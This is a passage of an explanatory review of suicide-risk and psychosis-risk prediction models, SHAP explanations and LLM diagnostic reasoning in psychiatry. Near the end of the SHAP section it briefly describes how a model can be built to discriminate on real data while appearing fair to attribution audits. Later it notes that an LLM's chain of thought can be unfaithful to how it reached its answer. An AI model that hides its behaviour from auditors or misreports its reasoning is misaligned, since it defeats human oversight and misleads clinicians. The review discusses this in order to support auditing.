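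| Random forest | 0.846 | 17.2% | 11.1% | 10.9% |
| Neural network | 0.853 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 11.6% |
| Ensemble | 0.858 | 18.2% | 11.1% | 12.3% |

Across all outcomes and settings in the study, the ensemble's AUC was only 0.006 to 0.020 higher than the small regression's. The pattern was similar for men and women and across racial and ethnic groups.

The ensemble flagged 182 of every 1,000 visits that preceded an attempt, and the small regression flagged 160. Part of this gain came from flagging more people, since the figures imply that the ensemble flagged about 7 percent more visits overall. Both regressions also overstated the risk of the patients they flagged. When the small regression gave a risk of 15 percent, the actual risk was about 10 percent. Developers can correct this error by rescaling the output, without making the model more complicated.

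A regression with 100 inputs is hard to follow in practice. A psychiatrist could look up any weight but won't add up 100 terms during an appointment. Shortreed and colleagues acknowledge that even logistic regression becomes complex as the number of inputs grows. We can't tell from their study how well a rule short enough to fit on an index card would perform.

Most other comparisons agree with theirs. *Predicting suicide attempt or suicide death*, which used Swedish national registers, found very small differences between a regression and three more complex methods. In the newer *Predicting suicides among US Army soldiers*, a study of 800,579 people leaving the service, a lasso regression ranked people by risk as well as complex ensembles did over all but the shortest periods. That exception could matter to psychiatrists, who often need to know a patient's risk over the next few weeks. But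 Shortreed and colleagues found that the ensemble's lead after specialty visits was still small at 30 days (0.867 against 0.857).

### REACH VET and its published variables

In 2017 the VA introduced REACH VET, which scores all VA patients every month and flags the 0.1 percent with the highest risk at each facility. A coordinator then notifies a clinician, who reviews the patient's care and contacts the veteran. McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that the VA first built a logistic regression with 381 variables and then cut it to 61.

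Outsiders could read the list of variables. VA slides on the National Academies website name several prescriptions, including opioids, statins, mood stabilizers and the sleeping pill zolpidem. The slides also show three interactions, which are inputs that count only when two conditions hold together, including "divorced and male" and "widowed and male". *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a review of the program by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, lists the model's variables in an appendix.

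The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom The Fuller Project, reported that the model favored divorced and widowed men but no group of women. The model also left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, although both raise the risk of suicide among female veterans. About one in three women and one in 50 men tell their VA provider that they experienced sexual trauma in the military.

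Matthew Miller, the VA's director of suicide prevention, told reporters that the agency had considered military sexual trauma but that it was not among the strongest predictors of suicide. He said that being a man, especially a White man, was a stronger predictor, and that divorce or the death of a spouse predicted suicide only in men.

Both sides could be right about the variables, because a list of inputs can't show how well a model works for women. Men have a higher suicide rate, so an accurate model will flag more of them. It would be more useful to compare the share of female suicides that the model misses with the share of male suicides that it misses. The Markup reports that the VA declined to release data on flagged veterans without a formal records request.

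Research on another group of veterans shows why the list of inputs alone isn't enough. The model has no input for involvement with the criminal courts, although veterans with such involvement have one of the highest suicide rates among VA patients. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction model*, found that these veterans still made up 11.8 percent of flagged patients, compared with 0.8 percent of all patients. Other inputs, such as diagnoses and emergency visits, presumably stood in for the missing one. When Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025), in *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, added court involvement as an input, the predictions did not change. Leaving out sexual trauma may therefore have reduced accuracy less than critics feared, and adding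 it may help less than they hope, but only results for women could settle this.

Meerwijk and colleagues also found a fault that a list of variables would not reveal. In the data they extracted for March 2021, four inputs about psychiatric hospital stays were zero for every patient, which can hardly have been correct for millions of people. The problem may have been confined to their extract, but a working system could plausibly have the same one. A psychiatrist could catch it only if the screen showed her the input's value, such as "psychiatric admission in the past six months: no" for a patient discharged last month.

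Harris and colleagues measured the original model's accuracy on records from five months of 2018. In an average month, 179 of 6.3 million patients died by suicide within 30 days. The model flagged 6,276 patients, three or four of whom died by suicide in that time. Its PPV for suicide was 0.05 percent, and 98 percent of the deaths were among patients it had not flagged. Even if the 6,276 flagged patients had included all 179 who died, the PPV would have been below 3 percent. For attempts and deaths together, the PPV was 5.2 percent, close to that in the invented example above. The program was already running in 2018 and may have prevented some attempts, although the researchers think this made little difference.

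A score with so many false alarms can still lead to better care. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* associated the program with more completed appointments, more safety plans and fewer documented suicide attempts. GAO found that it identified veterans whom other screening programs had not flagged. Neither finding shows that the program reduced deaths. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* reported a hazard ratio for suicide of 1.25 after 12 months and 0.92 after 24 (below 1 means fewer deaths). Both confidence intervals included 1. The 24-month interval ran from 0.68 to 1.24, which is consistent with either a considerable benefit or some harm. The studies were not randomized. Kessler told Government Executive that, for the same effort, the VA could reach three times as many of the people who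 die by suicide if it applied a different model to recently hospitalized veterans.

The VA switched to REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), the new version includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence and drops race and ethnicity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model that uses 650 predictors and ensemble methods and was built on the records of more than 7 million veterans. The summary reports that the model identifies more cases than before and performs equitably across demographic groups.

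Critics objected to the VA's earlier model after reading its 61 variables, and the VA responded with a model that is much harder to read. A reporter could spot "divorced and male" in a regression, but in an ensemble the effect of divorce may depend on dozens of other inputs. Because the VA changed the patients, predictors and method at the same time, a better result doesn't show that the added complexity was necessary. Judging fairness now depends on published results for each group, which are better evidence than a variable list if outsiders can check them.

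### Alerts in neurology clinics

Walsh and colleagues at Vanderbilt built VSAIL, a random forest that predicts suicide attempts within 30 days. It uses age, sex, race, diagnoses, medicines, past hospital use and a measure of how deprived the patient's zip code is. In their 2021 study, they ran it on 77,973 patients without showing anyone the scores. The AUC for attempts was 0.80 across the medical center but only 0.54 in its psychiatric settings, little better than chance. The researchers suggest it did worse there because risk factors such as a psychiatric diagnosis are too common to separate patients, attempts were few, and psychiatric care itself changes the outcome.

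Models also differ in how well they perform in a new population. Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, tested two published models on 16,835 patients. One had an AUC of 0.81 for suicide attempts within 90 days. The other had an AUC of 0.68, barely above the local screening program's 0.66. Xiao, Walsh and colleagues, in *Suicide Risk Models Are Ready—Our Health Systems Are Not*, argue that health systems lack the shared infrastructure to run such evaluations and choose between models.

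The Vanderbilt team then ran a randomized trial of alerts based on VSAIL, reported in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025). They chose neurology clinics because some neurological diseases, such as Huntington's, raise the risk of suicide and the clinics did not screen everyone. Between August 2022 and February 2023, the model scored patients at 7,732 visits. The predicted risk was at least 2 percent at 596 visits (8 percent), and the software randomly assigned each of these to one of two alerts.

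The interruptive alert opened a window on the clinician's screen and showed an icon in the patient's summary panel. The passive alert showed only the panel entry, with the words "elevated suicide risk score", and hovering over it opened the same window. From that window, the clinician could choose to assess the patient with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard set of questions about suicidal thoughts and behavior, or in some other way.

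| | Interruptive alert | Passive alert |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

In the same clinics a year earlier, clinicians had documented an assessment at 8 percent of comparable visits. The interruption clearly prompted more decisions to screen. The paper describes the difference as 18-fold, but that is an odds ratio, and the rate was about 11 times as high. Only about half of the decisions to screen after an interruptive alert led to a documented assessment. Some clinicians may have asked the questions without recording the answers, and others may have clicked just to close the window.

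The trial measured whether clinicians screened patients, not whether they judged the score well, and it was too small to show whether suicidal behavior fell. Every patient in it had a high score, so the trial can't show whether clinicians would have responded differently to a mistaken alert. An alert that picked patients at random might also have led to screening 42 percent of the time. It is also unclear whether the clinicians who declined to screen had good reasons. Clinicians commented at only 40 visits, mostly on whether they had screened the patient and what they found, and four called the alert inappropriate.

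The predicted risks look far too high. They averaged a little over 3 percent, so if they had been accurate, about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide within 30 days. The researchers found no attempts in the records. They could have missed attempts that patients never reported or that other hospitals treated, and screening might have prevented a few. But the predictions also appeared too high in the 2021 study, where attempts followed only 0.4 percent of the predictions of 2 percent or more in hospital settings without universal screening.

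### What clinicians want to know about a flag

Lily Brown and colleagues asked 139 mental health clinicians in an online survey how they would interpret a suicide-risk flag. Healio's *Features of suicide risk flags detected via machine learning* reports that over 94 percent wanted to know which features had led to the flag, and over 88 percent said the features would influence treatment. Increased suicidal thoughts were more likely to change their decisions than age or physical illness. Clinicians were most likely to respond with a safety plan, though 21 percent would have used a "no-suicide contract", in which the patient promises not to make an attempt. The survey asked only what clinicians would do, and they may act differently with real patients.

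Interest in the features behind a score can lead clinicians to take an association for a cause, a mistake London warned about. REACH VET's original list includes mood stabilizers, which a doctor may prescribe precisely because a patient is in danger. A model trained on such records could give the prescription a positive weight even if the drug protects the patient. If the flag then lists "mood stabilizer" as a reason, the explanation would be faithful to the model, but a clinician might wonder whether to stop the drug, which could be the wrong thing to do.

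Features are safer to use for checking the record, since a listed overdose may have been an accidental double dose of blood pressure pills. Clinicians in the survey also preferred a score that misses no patient at risk, which means more false alarms. Brown warned that clinicians might start to ignore the alarms.

### When the clinician and the score disagree

Suppose the program flags the 34-year-old, but her psychiatrist interviews her carefully and thinks the risk is low. Researchers who attended a 2019 meeting at the National Institute of Mental Health developed a way to think about such disagreements. Most health systems use the score and the clinician in series, meaning that the score selects patients and the clinician then assesses them and decides what happens next. In a parallel arrangement, a patient receives help if either the score or the clinician indicates a risk.

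The choice matters a great deal. Take the invented score from before, which finds 50 percent of future attempts and wrongly flags 5 percent of other patients. Suppose a clinician finds 40 percent and wrongly worries about 10 percent, and that her errors are independent of the score's. The results for 100,000 patients, of whom 500 will make an attempt, would be:

| | Attempts found | False alarms | PPV |
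|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 250 | 4,975 | 4.8% |
| In series (both must agree) | 100 | 498 | 16.7% |
| In parallel (either is enough) | 350 | 14,428 | 2.4% |

In series, the clinicians rule out 90% of the false alarms, but they also dismiss 150 of the 250 patients the score correctly flagged. In parallel, they identify the most suicide attempts but have almost 15,000 people to follow up.

The researchers think using the score and the clinician's assessment in series makes sense if both are imperfect measures of the same risk, but less sense if they detect different risks. For example, a score might be better at detecting long-term danger from years of records, while a clinician might be better at recognizing immediate danger. The score might also work best for people with a known psychiatric disorder, and the clinician for people without one. In those cases, a reassuring interview shouldn't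 cancel the score's flag.

To test whether the score detects risk that clinicians miss, health systems could record the clinician's rating next to each score and then count suicide attempts. If both measure the same risk, patients whom only one rates as high should have fewer attempts than patients whom both rate as high. If patients flagged only by the score attempt suicide just as often as those flagged by both, the score is detecting something that clinicians miss. However, clinicians rarely record their ratings in a usable form. Disagreement is common. Among veterans in the VA model's top 0.1 percent, treating clinicians had marked only about a fifth as high risk.

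*Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) describes how researchers at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, studied 89,957 patients whom 2,577 clinicians had assessed at 12 hospitals. After a structured interview, each clinician rated the patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers compared these ratings with statistical models that used the 87 items clinicians had filled in during the assessment. The table gives the AUC for suicide attempts within 90 days.

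| Setting | Clinician's overall rating | Model using the clinician's 87 items |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The models used only what clinicians had recorded, so the clinicians were evidently collecting useful facts but combining them less well than a formula could. The comparison is a little unfair to the clinicians, because a four-step scale can't rank two patients who are both rated "moderate", while a model's probabilities can. Clinicians also act on their ratings. If a "high" rating leads to treatment that prevents an attempt, the rating looks like an error, whereas the researchers fitted the models to what happened after treatment.

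This differs from combining a clinician's rating with a score from the wider health record, which the Mass General Brigham researchers left for later work. Researchers at Vanderbilt had already combined answers to the Columbia scale with a record-based score for 120,398 adult visits, and the two together predicted suicide attempts better than either did alone.

Both approaches need a clinician to ask the questions first. If she hurries through the 87 items because a program will produce the rating anyway, the model will have worse information, but its output will look just as precise.

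## Feature explanations for a psychosis-risk classifier

The Mass General Brigham models used 87 items that a clinician had filled in. CHiRPE, a program developed in Melbourne, uses a transcript of the whole interview and needs no clinician ratings. It labels the person as either healthy or at high risk of psychosis, and shows which parts of the interview led to the label. The paper *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the program and reports how 28 clinical experts rated its explanations.

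### The high-risk state

A hypothetical 19-year-old student has begun to feel that people on the bus are talking about him, though he can usually talk himself out of it. A few times a month he hears mumbling from the next room when nobody is there, and wonders if it's the pipes. He isn't psychotic, because he still doubts these experiences, but a psychiatrist might consider him at clinical high risk for psychosis. The criteria cover milder symptoms like his, brief psychotic episodes, and inherited vulnerability combined with a decline in functioning.

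Most people who meet the criteria for clinical high risk of psychosis don't become psychotic in the next few years. *A Clinical Perspective on Multidimensional Assessment of Clinical High-Risk States for Psychosis* (Vasiliu, Marinescu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which about 25 percent of 9,222 high-risk people developed a psychotic disorder within three years. In another meta-analysis, of 4,477 people seeking help, 14.7 percent of those who met the criteria became psychotic, compared with 1.6 percent of those who didn't. About three-quarters of high-risk people also have another mental disorder, most often a mood or anxiety disorder.

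CHiRPE uses transcripts of the PSYCHS, an interview about 15 symptoms such as suspiciousness, ideas of guilt and hearing things. The interviewer rates each symptom from 0 to 6, where 3 to 5 is the high-risk range and 6 is psychosis. The designers aimed for the first interview to average at most 90 minutes (Woods, Parker and colleagues, 2023, *Development of the PSYCHS*). That is still long for a busy clinic, so a program that could take over the rating is attractive.

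### From transcript to explanation

CHiRPE processes a transcript in four steps:

1. **Split.** The software matches the interviewer's words to the standard PSYCHS questions and sorts the conversation into the 15 symptom domains.
2. **Summarize.** A small LLM, Mistral-7B, rewrites each part as a paragraph in the third person, then revises the paragraph to add anything important it left out.
3. **Classify.** BERT, an older and much smaller language model, labels each summary "high risk" or "healthy". The majority label becomes the label for the whole transcript.
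4. **Explain.** SHAP, a feature attribution method, scores each word in the summaries. The software then turns these scores into charts or text.

The classifier receives only the summaries, so SHAP can explain only the effect of words in a summary. Suppose the student says he heard mumbling once, during a fever, and the LLM writes "he reports hearing mumbling". SHAP may correctly show that this phrase pushed the output toward high risk. The explanation would describe the classifier accurately but mislead a psychiatrist who took the phrase for what the student said. One of the experts who rated CHiRPE was unsure whether the system had received the full transcript or only a summary.

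The final label is a majority vote across about fifteen summaries, so SHAP values for the summary about suspiciousness explain only one of the votes. Under the interview's criteria, a single symptom in the high-risk range can qualify someone as high risk if it occurs often enough. To classify someone with only one symptom correctly, the classifier must find signs of high risk in summaries about symptoms the person doesn't have, and it is not obvious what those signs would be.

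### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP adapts a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs and the payoff is the difference between the output for this patient and the average output for a comparison group. The attribution for input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ].

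Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in *S* have the patient's values and the other inputs vary as they do in the comparison group. The second bracket is the change in the average output when input *i* becomes known. The first bracket weights that change by the chance that exactly the inputs in *S* would come before *i* if the inputs became known one at a time in random order.

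A hypothetical model has two yes-or-no inputs, suspiciousness and hearing things. Its risk score is 10 for someone with neither symptom, 20 for suspiciousness alone, 30 for hearing things alone, and 80 for both. The inputs interact, because both symptoms together add 70 points, far more than the 30 points their separate effects add up to. In the comparison group, each symptom occurs in half the people, independently of the other, so the average score is (10 + 20 + 30 + 80)/4 = 35.

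The student has both symptoms and scores 80. If the model is given only that he is suspicious, its average output is (20 + 80)/2 = 50. If it is given only that he hears things, the average is (30 + 80)/2 = 55. With two inputs, both weights in the formula are ½, so each input's attribution is its average contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added.

| Order in which the inputs become known | Suspiciousness adds | Hearing things adds |
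|---|---|---|
| Suspiciousness first | 50 − 35 = 15 | 80 − 50 = 30 |
| Hearing things first | 80 − 55 = 25 | 55 − 35 = 20 |
| **Average (the SHAP value)** | **20** | **25** |

The attributions sum to 45, which is the student's score minus the average score (80 − 35). Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that, for a fixed v, this is the only way to divide the output that satisfies three reasonable conditions: the attributions add up correctly, a missing input gets zero, and an input's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input matters more.

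A summary of 200 words has 2²⁰⁰ subsets, which is too many to calculate the values exactly. The software has to estimate them, for example by hiding samples of words and running the classifier again. Scoring each word separately also suits language badly, because a word's meaning depends on the words around it. In "he denies hearing voices", the word "denies" reverses the meaning of the rest, so a reader learns little from a separate score for "voices".

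### What a clinician may wrongly infer

Without suspiciousness, the student would have scored 30, which is the score the model gives for hearing things alone. A psychiatrist who sees "suspiciousness: +20" may think the score would have been 60. The +20 understates the difference because much of the score comes from the combination of the two symptoms, and SHAP splits the credit for that between them.

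It would be a worse mistake to conclude that treating his suspiciousness would lower his risk of psychosis. A model can give weight to something that doesn't cause the outcome, as REACH VET does with mood stabilizers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that researchers have made this kind of mistake in applied papers, describing a feature as having "caused" a prediction or as more important for the underlying phenomenon. No standard attribution method can show either without further assumptions.

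Attributions also depend on the comparison group. Suppose the developers compare the student with patients at a clinic where 90 percent hear things and half are suspicious. The average score there is 51, and the same calculation gives suspiciousness 24 points and hearing things only 5. The model and the student's score of 80 are unchanged, but hearing things is no longer the larger contribution because most of the comparison patients hear things too. Neither result is wrong, but a psychiatrist can't interpret either one without knowing the comparison group.

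Correlated symptoms are harder still. Suppose a model uses insomnia and ignores fatigue, giving 50 points to people with insomnia and 10 to everyone else. Half the comparison group has insomnia, half has fatigue, and 90 percent have both or neither. A patient with both symptoms scores 50 and the group average is 30, so SHAP has a 20-point difference to divide between the two symptoms.

The result depends on how the software fills in an input that it treats as unknown. The marginal method draws the missing symptom from the whole comparison group, while the conditional method draws it only from people who share the patient's known symptoms. If the patient is tired, insomnia is 90 percent likely, so under the conditional method fatigue alone raises the expected score from 30 to 46. The conditional method therefore credits fatigue even though the model never uses it.

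| Model and method | Insomnia | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses only insomnia, marginal | 20 | 0 |
| Model uses only insomnia, conditional | 12 | 8 |
| Model uses only fatigue, marginal | 0 | 20 |
| Model uses only fatigue, conditional | 8 | 12 |

The lower half of the table shows a second model that gives the same scores for fatigue instead of insomnia. The two models agree on 90 percent of patients, so a developer who retrained the program on slightly different data could easily end up with either. The patient's score would stay at 50 while the main reason for it switched from insomnia to fatigue, and a psychiatrist might think something about the patient had changed.

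*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that both methods are legitimate but suit different purposes. The marginal method shows what the model uses, but it tests the model on combinations of symptoms that may never occur in real people. The conditional method keeps to realistic patients and shows which symptoms carry information about the score. The marginal method is better for a psychiatrist who wants to know whether the program has used a wrong input. She can't tell from the label "SHAP" which method she is looking at, because Lundberg and Lee define the values conditionally and then offer the marginal version as an approximation.

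### How accurate CHiRPE is

Fong and colleagues had 943 transcripts (the abstract gives 944) from 581 people aged 12 to 30 at 24 sites in an international study of schizophrenia. About 84 percent carried the high-risk label and the rest came from healthy controls. The researchers set aside a fifth of the data for testing and tried three versions of BERT, two of which had extra training on clinical or mental-health text. All three were over 90 percent accurate, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.97. The published percentages imply these counts:

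| Classifier | High-risk transcripts recognized | Healthy transcripts recognized | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 129 of 140 | 27 of 31 | 91% |
| ClinicalBERT | 130 of 140 | 25 of 31 | 91% |
| MentalBERT | 138 of 140 | 18 of 31 | 91% |

A program that labeled everyone high risk would have been 82 percent accurate on this test. MentalBERT and BERT were equally accurate, but MentalBERT misclassified 13 healthy transcripts and BERT only 4. This difference is uncertain because the test included so few healthy transcripts.

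The researchers credit most of the improvement over a plain BERT, which was 84 percent accurate, to splitting the interview by symptom. But the plain version's percentages are consistent with a different test set, one with 48 healthy transcripts out of 174, so the two accuracies aren't directly comparable. The plain version identified only 23 of those 48 as healthy, so the full pipeline seems much better at recognizing healthy people. However, the full pipeline's AUC was 0.95, against 0.94 for the plain version, which suggests that for BERT much of the gain came from where the program set the cutoff between the two labels.

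Healthy controls are also an easy comparison. A clinic has to distinguish high-risk patients from others who are anxious, depressed or not sleeping, and *Discriminative validity of Clinical High-Risk Status for Psychosis among help-seekers* notes that research has neglected this group. Woods and colleagues cite an estimate that 19 percent of young people seeking psychiatric care are at high risk. If ClinicalBERT kept its sensitivity of 93 percent and specificity of 81 percent in such a clinic, its PPV would be 53 percent, compared with 96 percent for the study's mix of patients and controls. ClinicalBERT would probably do worse than that, because distressed patients resemble the high-risk group more than healthy people do.

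In one of the paper's sample explanations, under "ideas of guilt", the sentence that pushed the classifier furthest toward high risk describes someone who constantly dwells on past problems, to the point that it affects daily life. This distinguishes the person from a healthy volunteer, but many depressed patients would say the same, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognize distress.

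CHiRPE learned to reproduce labels that trained research assistants had assigned. It does not predict who will become psychotic. Other researchers have built models for the separate task of predicting the outcome of psychosis.

### Which explanations clinicians preferred

The 28 experts included psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and research assistants. In a ten-minute questionnaire, they rated seven explanation formats for interpretability on a scale from 1 to 5. Two were standard SHAP displays, and the researchers had developed the other five in consultation with clinicians.

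| Format | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of the most influential words | 2.18 |
| Transcript or summary with words colored by influence | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptom domains | 3.71 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| One short narrative with a quotation from the patient | 4.08 |
| Symptom chart plus one narrative | 4.32 |
| Several narratives, for different symptoms | 4.21 |

The experts clearly disliked the word-level displays. They rated the chart with a narrative highest, but the differences among the last four formats were not statistically significant.

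These ratings show which explanations clinicians find plausible. In the questionnaire, clinicians read that CHiRPE was more than 90 percent accurate and answered whether they understood why it had made its decision. They didn't have to spot a wrong label or decide what to do for a patient, so the results can't show whether any format is faithful to the model's reasoning or improves clinicians' decisions.

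The popular formats may be less faithful than the unpopular ones. A second LLM, Qwen3-4B, writes the narratives, and an automated check found that 6.76 percent of their statements contradicted the source. If a narrative makes three statements and the errors are independent, about one narrative in five would contain a contradiction. The symptom chart averages SHAP values within each domain, so its bars may not add up to any classifier output. The sentence format avoids both problems by reproducing text that the classifier received, and it scored almost as well as the favorite. But it shows only the sentences that most favor a high-risk label, so a psychiatrist does not see any text that counted against that label.

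Hospital clinicians also seem to like well-presented attributions. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), 39 nurses and physicians looked at five invented patients whom a model had flagged as likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. They saw three types of explanation for each patient. Attributions gave scores for the measurements that had raised the risk. Counterfactuals showed which measurements would have to change, and how, for the patient to drop below the high-risk threshold. Rules listed conditions that were enough to keep the patient above it.

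Clinicians rated how much they agreed that each type of explanation had increased their trust in the model, on a scale from −2 to +2. Attributions averaged 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30. Attributions also scored highest for helping clinicians understand the model and for being easy to understand, though most of these differences were no longer significant when the researchers asked again at the end. Almost half of the clinicians wanted to see more than one type of explanation together, and 77 percent preferred attributions that showed only the top few features.

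The model was not psychiatric, and the researchers had checked that all five patients looked high-risk, so the clinicians had no false alarms to reject. Brown and colleagues caution that explanations can lead to worse decisions when the prediction is wrong. Other researchers have tested this danger with advice on antidepressants. The clinicians also ranked the five features they thought most important for each patient, and changed these rankings more after seeing attributions than after seeing the other types of explanation. Brown and colleagues count this influence as a benefit, but it could also be the confusion described above, in which clinicians treat facts about a model as facts about the patient.

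Ratings of trust may not predict behavior. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports on a 2020 talk by the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, whose research found that experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from AI, but the advice influenced them just as much.

### Reassurance without a check

In 2021 Ghassemi and two colleagues published a well-known objection to explanations of this kind in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to the summary in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), explanations can be useful for understanding a model in general but not for judging a single case. The clinician often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular patient, and falls back on intuition. If a program highlights a kidney on a scan, a radiologist may assume it recognized the kidney, when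 it may have responded to something else in the same place.

Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself, while an entry in a health record has a clear meaning. If a program's explanation lists a patient's weight and blood sugar, a doctor can consider whether those are sensible grounds for the prediction, and may notice that the program did not use a worrying lab result.

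A psychiatrist can only partly check CHiRPE's explanations. She can read "he reports hearing mumbling", go back to the transcript and find that he had a fever. But she can't tell whether the classifier responded to the mumbling or to a phrase that is common in high-risk summaries, or whether the sentence deserved as much weight as it got. Checking the transcript can reveal a false input, but if every input is true, a plausible explanation gives her little reason to doubt a wrong label.

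The other part of the reply is that explanations help developers and auditors. Ghassemi largely agrees, and said in her 2020 talk that people should use them to audit and monitor systems. Cinà and colleagues add that developers could discard a clinically implausible model before anyone pays for a trial.

An audit of this kind could uncover at least one possible fault in CHiRPE. Interviewers tend to ask more follow-up questions when an answer worries them, and the LLM is instructed to include the interviewer's questions. The classifier might therefore be detecting the interviewer's suspicion, which would make it useless as a replacement for a skilled interviewer. Developers could collect the sentences with the highest SHAP values across all the transcripts and count how many describe questions instead of answers. They could then delete those sentences and rerun the classifier to see how many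 labels changed. A psychiatrist could not do this from one patient's explanation.

Auditors would have to test the attribution method too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median correlation between the methods' rankings of the same features was below 0.5. They recommend a test in which researchers plant a meaningless word in the training texts, confirm that the model has learned to rely on it, and check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top.

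Even an explanation method that passes testing can fail if the developer wants to hide how the model behaves. SHAP often runs a model on unrealistic inputs, such as combinations of symptoms that no patient has. Researchers have shown that someone can build a model that discriminates when given real people's data but not when given those inputs, so the explanations look fair. An auditor would have a better chance of catching such a model by comparing its errors across groups of real patients.

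## Written reasoning from large language models

SHAP produces numbers or colored words that a psychiatrist must interpret. An LLM can write reasons for a diagnosis in full sentences that look like a colleague's notes, without a separate explanation method. But the same network generates both the diagnosis and the reasons, each as a likely continuation of the preceding text.

### How a model produces a diagnosis and its reasons

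An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the network takes in all the text so far, including the instructions, the patient's notes and anything it has already written, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Suppose a psychiatrist pastes her notes on a 28-year-old patient into a large language model and asks for a diagnosis with reasons. The patient has felt low for six weeks, sleeps badly and has heard a voice telling her she is worthless. If the model writes "major depressive disorder with psychotic features" and then lists its reasons, those reasons are a post-hoc explanation and can't have influenced the diagnosis, which was already written. If the software had happened to pick the first token of "schizoaffective disorder" instead, the model would probably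 have given reasons for that.

Developers train reasoning models to write out lengthy reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model uses this text when it calculates the answer, so the text can change the answer. But the answer also depends directly on the notes, through billions of arithmetic operations that never appear as words. A detail in the notes may make the model far more likely to give one diagnosis than the others before it writes any reasoning. The chain of thought could then list symptoms that fit the diagnosis but leave out that detail, or include steps that had no effect on the answer.

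Unlike a rule trace, a chain of thought can therefore be unfaithful.

### Does reasoning improve the diagnosis?

Sarma and colleagues tested whether extra reasoning helps in their 2026 study of direct answers. They gave 106 teaching vignettes to two ordinary LLMs, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and to two reasoning models, o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also tried a procedure called self-verification. Software presented the model's diagnoses two at a time, each pair in a fresh prompt, and asked whether the patient needed both diagnoses or whether one explained the other better. If the model kept only one, the software deleted the other, so the procedure could shorten a list but never add to it.

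The last two columns of the table come from the study's counts of right and wrong diagnoses before and after self-verification.

| Model | Sensitivity, before → after | PPV, before → after | Wrong diagnoses removed | Right diagnoses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.53 → 0.63 | 54 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.57 → 0.64 | 36 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 0.79 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.67 | 19 | 6 |
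| o3-pro (reasoning) | 0.82 → 0.78 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 8 | 9 |

Reasoning models had a significantly higher positive predictive value than non-reasoning models, and self-verification also raised it. Neither reasoning nor self-verification changed sensitivity significantly. Self-verification removed more wrong diagnoses than correct ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the reverse was true for o3-pro. The study may have been too small to show whether self-verification helps reasoning models less. Every model gave at least one diagnosis for a vignette in which none applied.

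These results show that extra text can improve an answer, but not that a psychiatrist could learn from the text how the model reached that answer, because the researchers asked only for a list of diagnoses and did not analyze the reasoning. A log of the self-verification step would be somewhat more useful to her. If it showed that the model had dropped an anxiety disorder in favor of depression, she could decide whether she agreed, even without knowing why the model made the change.

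### Cases with two possible diagnoses

The notes on the 28-year-old don't record whether she has ever heard the voice when her mood was normal. If she has heard it for at least two weeks outside any mood episode, the diagnosis could be schizoaffective disorder. Until someone asks her, both diagnoses are possible.

*MENTALBENCH* (2026) tests how LLMs handle this kind of uncertainty. Its developers worked with psychiatric experts to turn the DSM-5 criteria for 23 disorders into a network of rules, then used it to generate 24,750 invented cases. Some cases are complete chart summaries, and others are patients' own incomplete accounts. In a third group, the symptoms fit two disorders and the detail that would separate them is missing. A fourth group includes that detail. The model chose from four possible diagnoses for each case. In the third and fourth groups, it could choose one or more, and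 its answer counted as correct only if it included every right diagnosis and no wrong ones.

| Model | Chart summary | Patient's account | Two diagnoses possible | Deciding detail given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 90% | 22% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 91% | 15% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 88% | 35% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 85% | 84% | 54% | 29% |

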